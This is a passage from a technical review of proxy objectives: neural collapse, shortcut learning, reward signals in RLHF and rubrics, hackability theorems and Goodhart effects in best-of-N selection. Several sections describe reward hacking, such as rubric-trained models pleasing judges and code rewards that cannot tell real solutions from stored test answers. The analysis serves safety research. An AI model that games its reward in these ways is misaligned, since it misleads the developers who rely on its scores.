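Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is the closest that ordinary training comes to the mergers in the theorems. If training continues after a classifier labels all its training examples correctly, the representations of the examples in each class tend to gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread far apart. Researchers measure the collapse by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between class averages, so a value of zero means complete collapse.

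Complete collapse would discard information that any finer task needs. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, imagine a network that learns only to distinguish animals from objects, with five kinds of each. If the network maps every animal to one point and every object to another, no classifier given only these points can identify the specific kind of animal or object more than 20% of the time.

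Real networks stop short of this. In experiments on five image collections, Hui and colleagues found that training examples often collapsed but new examples never did. Collapse on the training data can also take longer than people usually train. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) looked for it in four standard image and text benchmarks and found no strong evidence of it at the usual length of training. Its measure of collapse had still not approached zero after more than three times as many steps.

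Even partial collapse may do harm, however. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on ImageNet with nine loss functions. The network correctly labelled 77.0% of new ImageNet pictures with the standard loss and 77.9% with one called cosine softmax. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on their final representations to identify the model of a car. The classifiers were right 60.3% of the time with the standard loss and 36.7% of the time with cosine softmax. Every loss function that beat the standard one on ImageNet also separated the ImageNet classes more sharply, with less variation inside each class.

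Accuracy in recognising pet breeds hardly changed, at 92.0% and 91.1%, probably because ImageNet's categories include many dog breeds, so the training labels already required those distinctions.

The differences between the loss functions appeared only in the last layers of the networks. When Kornblith and colleagues continued training the whole network on cars, both versions reached 91.3%. Hui and colleagues, however, found a disadvantage that remained even after they retrained the whole network. They trained networks on two broad classes, saved copies along the way and retrained each copy on the finer classes. The more collapsed copies ended with lower accuracy. But the copies came from different points in training, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

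Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared two layers of one network. They discouraged collapse in the main part and added a final block with fixed weights that encouraged it. Averaged over eight unfamiliar collections of images, probes had an error rate of 41.85% on the main part's output and 66.36% on the final block's. By the data processing inequality, the final block cannot contain any information about the picture that the main part lacks. The final block still did better on the original task, with an error rate of 12.62% against 15.52%, and at flagging pictures of unfamiliar kinds. The researchers designed the two parts to differ, so a gap this large is not typical of ordinary networks. The same type of network without these changes had an error rate of 49.54% on the unfamiliar collections.

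Researchers disagree about whether collapse is bad for later tasks. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse extends to new examples and even to new classes, which makes it easier to train a classifier for a new class from a few examples. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that their theoretical result requires many training classes with many examples in each. This requirement explains part of the disagreement, because telling many classes apart takes far more distinctions than telling animals from objects, and some of those distinctions will also separate new classes. It cannot explain all of it, because Kornblith and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet's thousand classes.

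A representation can also be compact in some directions and varied in others. For networks that learn without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires tight clusters only along the directions that matter to a decision. Variation in the remaining directions could still be useful for other tasks.

### Shortcuts and features that a network ignores

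A network can represent the right feature and still base its answers on another. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the label. For example, networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that hospitals had placed in the images. A network that uses such a shortcut scores well on the proxy as long as the shortcut works on the training data.

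Networks tend to rely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that predicts the label just as well or better. This tendency, called simplicity bias, makes shortcuts more likely. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020, and many people took this result as a sign that the networks had not learned the complex feature at all.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the test with probes. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half determined the label, but in one version of the training data the top half always agreed with it. A network trained on this version had 0% accuracy on its worst group of test images, those in which the halves disagreed. A linear probe could still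 identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothes or a second digit, but did poorly when it showed cars and trucks. When 1% or 5% of the training images had halves that disagreed, probes recovered the bottom half almost as well as possible in every case, including cars and trucks.

The same researchers used Waterbirds, an image dataset for training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. When they removed those exceptions, the trained network correctly classified only 38.4% of its worst group of test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network trained without the exceptions had a good representation of the bird but gave too much weight to the background.

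This suggests that replacing only the last layer could repair a network that relies on a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut did not work, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both tasks, because the shortcut had helped with the common cases. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the useful features. The networks for the two-part images had not been pretrained, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

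Retraining the last layer has limits. Image networks tend to judge objects by texture, while people go by shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without the usual textures, but a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it could help the worst-performing group but still left the network vulnerable to misleading correlations.

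Hill and colleagues investigated why the method works. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the examples for retraining had the same imbalance as the original data. The researchers' measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that retraining undid the effects of neural collapse. They found that retraining the last layer reliably helped only when the new examples were better balanced than the original ones. The representation already encoded both the bird and the background, and the balanced examples supplied the missing information about which of them mattered for the true objective.

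### How to tell erased information from unused information

Strictly, a representation erases a distinction only if it gives identical values to inputs that differ in that respect. This rarely happens with new inputs, because networks compute with finely graded numbers. More often, training shrinks a difference until a probe trained on the available examples can no longer separate it from other variation. Erasure is then a matter of degree, and an experimenter needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of a network trained directly to make the distinction.

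The features most likely to have been erased are the strength in Sevetlidis's narrow classifier and the cars and trucks that always appeared with a matching digit. In both cases, the network could score perfectly on the proxy by using another feature that was easier to extract. Networks usually kept the information when the representation was wide, when they had learned the feature in earlier training, or when even 1% of the training examples required it.

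If a probe falls short of the standard, the experimenter can give it more labelled examples and then try a more flexible probe. If accuracy climbs towards the standard, the information was present but hard to read. If accuracy levels off well below it, some information is probably missing, although it could still be encoded in a form the probe cannot read. Probing earlier layers helps to locate the loss. If a probe can read a feature from an early layer but not from the last one, the layers in between removed it or made it harder to read. If a strong network trained on the raw inputs cannot predict the feature, the inputs probably did not contain it.

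Retraining shows what a representation contains only if the representation stays fixed. If a new last layer then succeeds on new examples, the information must have been in the representation. Success after retraining the whole network does not show this, because the network can extract the information from the input again. The 91.3% accuracy on cars, for instance, shows that the photographs contained enough information to identify the car model, but not that the cosine softmax network's final representation did.

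Finally, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature. To test that, an experimenter has to change only that feature in the input and see whether the network's answer changes. Removing the feature can give a misleading result. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network may still respond to the top half of an image with the digit there blacked out, because a black square looks more like a 1, which has few white pixels, than like a 0.

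## How much of the true objective can a reward signal carry?

Developers often train a language model further on a reward, and any part of the true objective that the reward leaves out must reach the model some other way, for example through earlier training. A reward function gives each output only one number, but it does so for every possible output, so the whole function can hold a great deal of information. How much of that information concerns the true objective depends on how people build the reward function.

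### How judgements become a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and its score then serves as the proxy. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

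where r is the reward. Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Each choice provides at most one bit. It leaves out the rater's reasons, and it doesn't show whether both answers were bad.

Other developers use a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a judge, usually another model, applies to each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the standard formula,

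R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each of three easier criteria, such as a clear layout. An answer that meets only the easy criteria scores 6/11, or 0.55, and an answer that gives only the warning scores 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a weakness of the formula.

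A reward based on a rubric reflects only the qualities the rubric lists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model trained on rubric rewards with the same model before that training. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the earlier model's answers when they compared the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

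For code and mathematics, developers can use automatic tests to set the reward. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) describes a pass-or-fail reward as a single bit that does not show where or why a program failed. The reward usually provides less than one bit because the result is partly predictable. A result that is 99% predictable, for example, provides 0.08 bits on average. A program that solves the problem also gets the same mark as one that merely stores the expected test answers.

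### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues combine these losses in their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The evaluator gives answer y to prompt x a score e = C(z; x, y). Here z stands for the features that determine the answer's true value, and C is the compression that gives different answers the same score. RLHF compresses the varied judgements of many people. Feedback from an AI judge compresses that judge's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Automatic tests usually check only the final result, not the steps that led to it.

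According to the hypothesis, reward hacking arises when this compression combines with two other processes. Optimisation pushes the model towards answers that score well without being good, because these often take less effort to produce. The model and the evaluator may also adapt to each other during training in ways that preserve the evaluator's blind spots. Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that still affect the score after compression and that a model can easily exaggerate.

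The hypothesis organises many known failures, but compression alone does not imply any of them, as Wahi argues. Ten answers can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a ranking holds about 22 bits. The scores 1 to 10 record that ranking perfectly, however many features determined it. A score does harm only if it ties or reverses answers whose difference matters to the true objective. Which differences the reward preserves therefore matters more than how many features it combines.

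### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data may fit more than one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows when this matters. Let f(R) be the data that reward R would produce and g(R) be what a designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Similarly, a representation may merge two inputs only if the same answer is best for both.

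Comparisons cannot reveal a bonus that every answer gets, but this ambiguity is harmless because the bonus doesn't change which answer is best. Other ambiguity affects what an agent should do. Suppose a rater always correctly prefers a good result to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one. The rewards for the three results could be 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2 and 0. An agent must choose between a certain middling result and an even chance of good or bad, which gives an average reward of 1.5. It should gamble if the middling result has a reward of 1 and play safe if it has a reward of 2, but the rater's choices are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which option is better.

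A rater who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the true objective than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much better one result is than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better of two results 88% of the time if the difference in reward is 2, and 73% of the time if it is 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring the difference this way requires enough data to measure each frequency exactly, and mistakes that follow the assumed formula.

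In practice, nobody knows the formula that raters' mistakes follow. If a rater picks one option over another 73% of the time, the rater could be attentive and the difference in reward 1, or the rater could have half the attention and the difference could be 2. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that raters may have default habits, and proves that for any reward and any levels of attention, some set of habits would produce exactly the observed choices. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind cannot resolve this, so researchers need outside evidence about attention or habits.

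A small additional measurement can sometimes supply information that comparisons between answers lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that estimates both the average value of an answer and how much people's valuations of it vary. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these estimates, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The model can recover both quantities if the data also include how often each answer exceeds each of two fixed standards.

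An ambiguity in a learned reward can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose a delivery route leads to either of two streets with equal odds, and researchers infer the driver's rewards from how often the driver takes it. They might learn that the route is worth 5 on average, but the streets could be worth 5 each, or 0 and 10. The difference doesn't matter until the roads change so that the route always leads to the first street. Skalse and colleagues prove that in such cases the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparing the two streets directly could have resolved the ambiguity before the roads changed.

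### What happens when raters have different reasons?

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice or why. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from that input. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less.

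Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving the grants out. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, users would lose 0.4 on average, and the comparisons would be the same. The data therefore cannot show whether mentioning the grants is good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method that learns from such comparisons, however many it has, will in some cases rank the options differently from their average value.

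If raters compare all pairs equally often, the standard method learns a reward that ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking can be wrong even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Suppose 60% of users value answers A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, and users always choose the answer they value more. A has the highest average value, but the learned reward ranks B first, because B beats the other answers 70% of the time on average and A only 60%.

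| Answer | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. B still gets the highest learned reward, because everyone prefers it to C. If the developers had left C out, A would have got the highest learned reward. So the learned reward depends on which alternatives the developers happened to include.

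*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of damage as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. In the example, a system that always gives answer B has a distortion of 6/1.4, or about 4.3. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ranking learned from pooled data matches the ranking by average value if the differences between people are random noise of the same kind for every option.

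Collecting different data can also help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that the average value cannot be recovered from one comparison per user, and studies how many times each user should compare the same pair. If users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry noise model, a student who gains 20 units will choose the grants almost every time and one who gains 2 will choose them 88% of the time, so repeated comparisons can help tell them apart. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking people to pick the best of three answers can reveal which preferences go together, such as whether people who like one answer also tend to like another, which pairwise choices cannot reveal.

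In other cases, the comparisons contain the information, but reducing them to a single score loses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public collection of comparisons in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labelling which criterion the raters had used. They tested whether the models scored harmful answers higher than harmless ones on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully.

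| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers next trained a model on both halves to predict a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. Some answers got a wide range because they were helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, the harmful answer scored higher in 13.4% of cases, and the scores agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. The model still had no information about which instruction the raters had followed, but its wide ranges indicated that their standards conflicted.

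### How restrictive is an unhackable proxy?

A designer who knows the true reward may still want a simpler proxy that is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher under the proxy and the other scores higher under the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower that of the true reward. A proxy can still be unhackable when two policies tie under one reward but not the other.

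"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on what the rooms are worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

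The safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom gives an average reward of 0.5 for cleaning the attic half the time and 0 for cleaning only the kitchen. The true values of these policies are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse one higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Randomness lets an agent exchange a small amount of one thing for any small amount of another, so the proxy must score every such exchange correctly. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

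If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is usually a useful unhackable proxy that is simpler than the true reward or different from it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. With only two policies of unequal value, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rate them equally. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of the world. For these agents, a safe approximation may not exist even when the list of policies is finite.

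These theorems set a very strict standard. A reversal that loses a penny counts the same as one that kills someone, and reversals that no training process would ever find also count. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change and get a low proxy reward for it. That would make the proxy hackable, but the reversal is not a practical concern.

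### How many bits must a safe proxy carry?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a looser standard, which requires only that the agent's results be good enough on average. They calculate how much information about the true reward the proxy needs to meet this standard.

In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward r* that gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome can be a whole future history, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The designer writes a proxy r̂ without knowing how the environment works. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls the proxy "consequentialist" because it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

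The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much information the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the designer describes the true reward in a k-bit message and the proxy depends only on that message, the data processing inequality implies that I(r*; r̂) is at most k bits.

The model has two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the best average true reward achievable by choosing a policy without any information. A robot with a random controller, for example, falls over and does little harm. The primordial value V̄ is the best average true reward achievable by choosing a goal without any information and having a fully competent agent pursue it. Such an agent might rearrange the world in ways nobody wants, so Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be near zero and well below V₀. They place a safety threshold V† between the two and call any average true reward below it catastrophic.

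Their main theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. It is the probability that an agent which knows the environment and aims for that outcome will succeed, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the uninformed goal. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2:

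D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A simple case in the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe and has one of a million colours, assigned at random. The environment picks one colour, and the agent can reach only outcomes of that colour. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing the colour, so for most colours, the outcome that the proxy scores highest must be safe.

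If 1% of outcomes are safe, an uninformed proxy ranks a safe outcome highest within a given colour 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) bits. The colours share no outcomes and the outcomes' values are independent, so information about one colour doesn't help with another, and the designer must supply at least this many bits for each of the million colours. D measures the information needed to identify a good outcome, and 1/p measures how many alternatives the designer needs in case some are out of reach.

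### Is the requirement prohibitive?

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01,

D = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If attainability is one in a million, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The table shows how this minimum changes with attainability.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information |
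|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 290 bytes |
| 1 in 1 million | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 290 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1 quadrillion | 290 terabytes |

For comparison, a reward model with 10 billion 16-bit parameters can hold at most 160 billion bits. The theorem would rule it out only if attainability were below about one in 69 billion. These figures are minimums, so a proxy that exceeds them may still be unsafe.

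Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger. In their coding example, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. But describing an outcome in full is different from identifying a safe one. Reducing the baseline term from 0.01 to one in a billion raises D only from 2.3 to 14 bits. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline term would have to be about one in 2^(16 trillion). Safe outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable recordings, since nearly all long strings of data are meaningless. But the theorem assumes that rewards are independent, which hardly fits such recordings, because a recording of a working power grid still shows a working grid after a few characters change.

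Under that assumption, learning that one blackout is bad tells you nothing about a blackout that lasts a minute longer. Real reward models, however, generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group.

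They argue that grouping makes little difference. If the environment has no randomness and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no more attainable than each of its members. The argument depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the bound remains 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them in about one environment in 1,000, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits.

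Many similar outcomes seem closer to the independent case. Two computer logs may differ only in their timestamps, and which one occurs depends on accidents outside the agent's control, but the agent can nearly always produce some log of that kind. A single group of outcomes that is almost always attainable would reduce the bound to 2.3 bits. One possible example is the group of all histories in which the agent stays idle and people run the grid as before.

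The theorem also assumes that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what is good. People's preferences developed in the actual world, so an agent that studies the world could learn something about them. Marklund and colleagues suggest reducing the designer's burden by letting the agent learn in this way and by continuing to give it feedback while it acts. Their bound applies only to a reward that the designer fixes in advance. Within those limits, the theorem shows how a proxy could need an impractical amount of information. But the claim that real proxies do need it rests on estimates of attainability, which nobody has measured.

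### What a weak optimiser can gain from a poor proxy

The same paper proves that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses a new mixture P that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the original mixture, and as λ grows it moves further towards whatever the proxy rewards. The theorem says that for any budget of bits above zero, some proxy within that budget and some positive λ give an average true reward above V₀. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Its only further condition is that the policies in the original mixture sometimes differ in true value.

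In the proof, the proxy equals a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. For very small λ, the average true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the original policies. The noise does not affect this initial rate, because on average it adds the same amount to the proxy scores of good and bad policies.

The gain can be tiny. Suppose the two original policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the true reward at first rises by only 0.001 for each unit of λ. The theorem guarantees that some pressure helps, but it does not give the best amount or a way for a designer who cannot observe the true reward to know when to stop.

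## Why does a proxy predict the goal less well the harder it is pushed?

Suppose a proxy score equals the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and goal is 0.71 across all options, but only about 0.32 among the top 2.3% by score, so the score is a poor guide to which of these top options is best. They are still much better than the average option, with a mean goal value 1.68 standard deviations higher.

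The correlation falls because the selected scores are close together. Options with a score of m have an average goal value of m/2, and their goal values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71. Selection cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 1.41 to 0.48 but doesn't change the variation in goal values at each score. The score therefore accounts for half the variance in the goal among all options but only a tenth among the selected ones. It provides 0.5 bits of information about the goal before selection and at most 0.08 bits afterwards.

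| Options kept | Average goal value | Correlation of score and goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 2.3% | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.18 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between proxy and goal always falls slowly when goal and error follow independent bell curves. It eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√log(1/α), where α is the share of options kept.

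### Best-of-N selection

Developers can apply this kind of selection to a language model without training it further. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. With the bell curves above, the returned answer has an average goal value of 1.09 if N is 10, 1.77 if N is 100 and 2.29 if N is 1,000.

The winner's score overstates its value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as

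√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. In the example, V is 1, λ is one half and m₁₀₀ is 2.51. The best of 100 answers therefore has an average score of 3.55, and half of that is error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most. It can even penalise accuracy. If ten people bid for an item worth the same to all of them, and one knows its exact value, that person wins only when the other nine all guess too low, or about once in 500 auctions.

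Researchers often use the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one to measure how hard a method pushes the proxy. For best-of-N selection, this is log N − (N − 1)/N nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. A thousand answers give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give 10, so each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats.

### When the error has heavy tails

If the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, selecting harder on the proxy always improves the average result. It may not if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

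Suppose a scorer measures the goal perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of hundreds of points. When the highest-scoring answer is chosen from a batch of 10, the batch rarely contains an answer with a bonus, and the chosen answer's average goal value is 1.5. With 100 answers the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000 it falls to 1.2, because most batches contain at least one answer with a bonus. With 10,000 the answer with the largest bonus is almost always chosen, and the average is about 0, no better than a random pick. Checking the scorer on 100 random answers would probably not have revealed the bug.

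If the goal value and the error both follow bell curves, a total score of 6 most likely comes from a goal value of 3 and an error of 3. That combination is about 8,000 times as likely as an average goal value with an error of 6. With heavy tails, a single extreme value is more likely than two fairly large ones. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score therefore mostly indicates a large error.

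In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about selecting options whose proxy score is above a threshold, assuming that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the selected options returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is no worse than not selecting at all. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

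The table shows what happens to the winner of best-of-N selection when the goal has a maximum. It follows the theorems in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

| Independent error | Winner's average goal value as N grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as a power law | Eventually returns to the average of all answers |

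The plateau occurs because the error has an exponential tail. However large the error already is, the chance that it is at least one point larger stays the same, so a higher score provides no further evidence about the goal.

When the error has heavier tails, the score can even correlate negatively with the goal among the selected options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law. An option with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the more a power-law error tends to exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 11 and the probability density of the error falls with the fourth power of its size. Among options that pass, those with a goal value of 1 have an average score of 16, and those with a goal value of 0 average 16.5. The correlation among selected options can fall to about −0.5 before it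 returns to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, a looser use of the term than Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

A high overall correlation is weak protection against such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can become counterproductive once the share of options kept falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.9, that is about half the options, and for 0.99 it is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are a rough guide for a bounded goal with power-law error. In one of their examples, the goal also had a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the error. The harm began only at about the top one in 4 million, while the formula's threshold was about one in 256.

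### What if the error depends on the goal?

These models assume that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, but Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice". For example, a grader may judge ordinary essays well but misjudge essays that students wrote to exploit the grader's habits, and those essays may be systematically bad. Dropping the assumption can make the results better or worse, depending on how the errors depend on the goal.

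Dependence between goal and error changes little in the benign case, where both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it changes how fast the average goal value rises and how fast the correlation between proxy and goal fades, but both still happen. Suppose the goal has four times the variance of the error. For high thresholds, the average goal value of the selected options is about 80% of the threshold if goal and error are independent, 71% if their correlation is 0.5, and 100% if it is −0.5. Negative dependence helps here because good options tend to score too low, so an option that still passes the threshold must be very good.

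Even when errors follow a bell curve, hard selection can fail if the spread of the errors depends on the goal. Suppose half the answers are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of −1. The scorer's errors average zero for both, but their standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. Among answers that score above 0, 70% are good. Above 2, the share falls to 50%, the same as with no selection, and above 4 it is only 3%. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection eventually favours whichever goal value has the most variable errors, even if that value is below average. In their simulations, best-of-N could do worse than random choice, even with a scorer that ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

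The loss can be worse still when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on the goal. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is small. Above a high threshold m, the average goal value is about 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. For a threshold of 10, this is 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.0001 if b is 5. A lighter tail lowers the average more here because an error of a given size then occurs only at a smaller goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every goal value.

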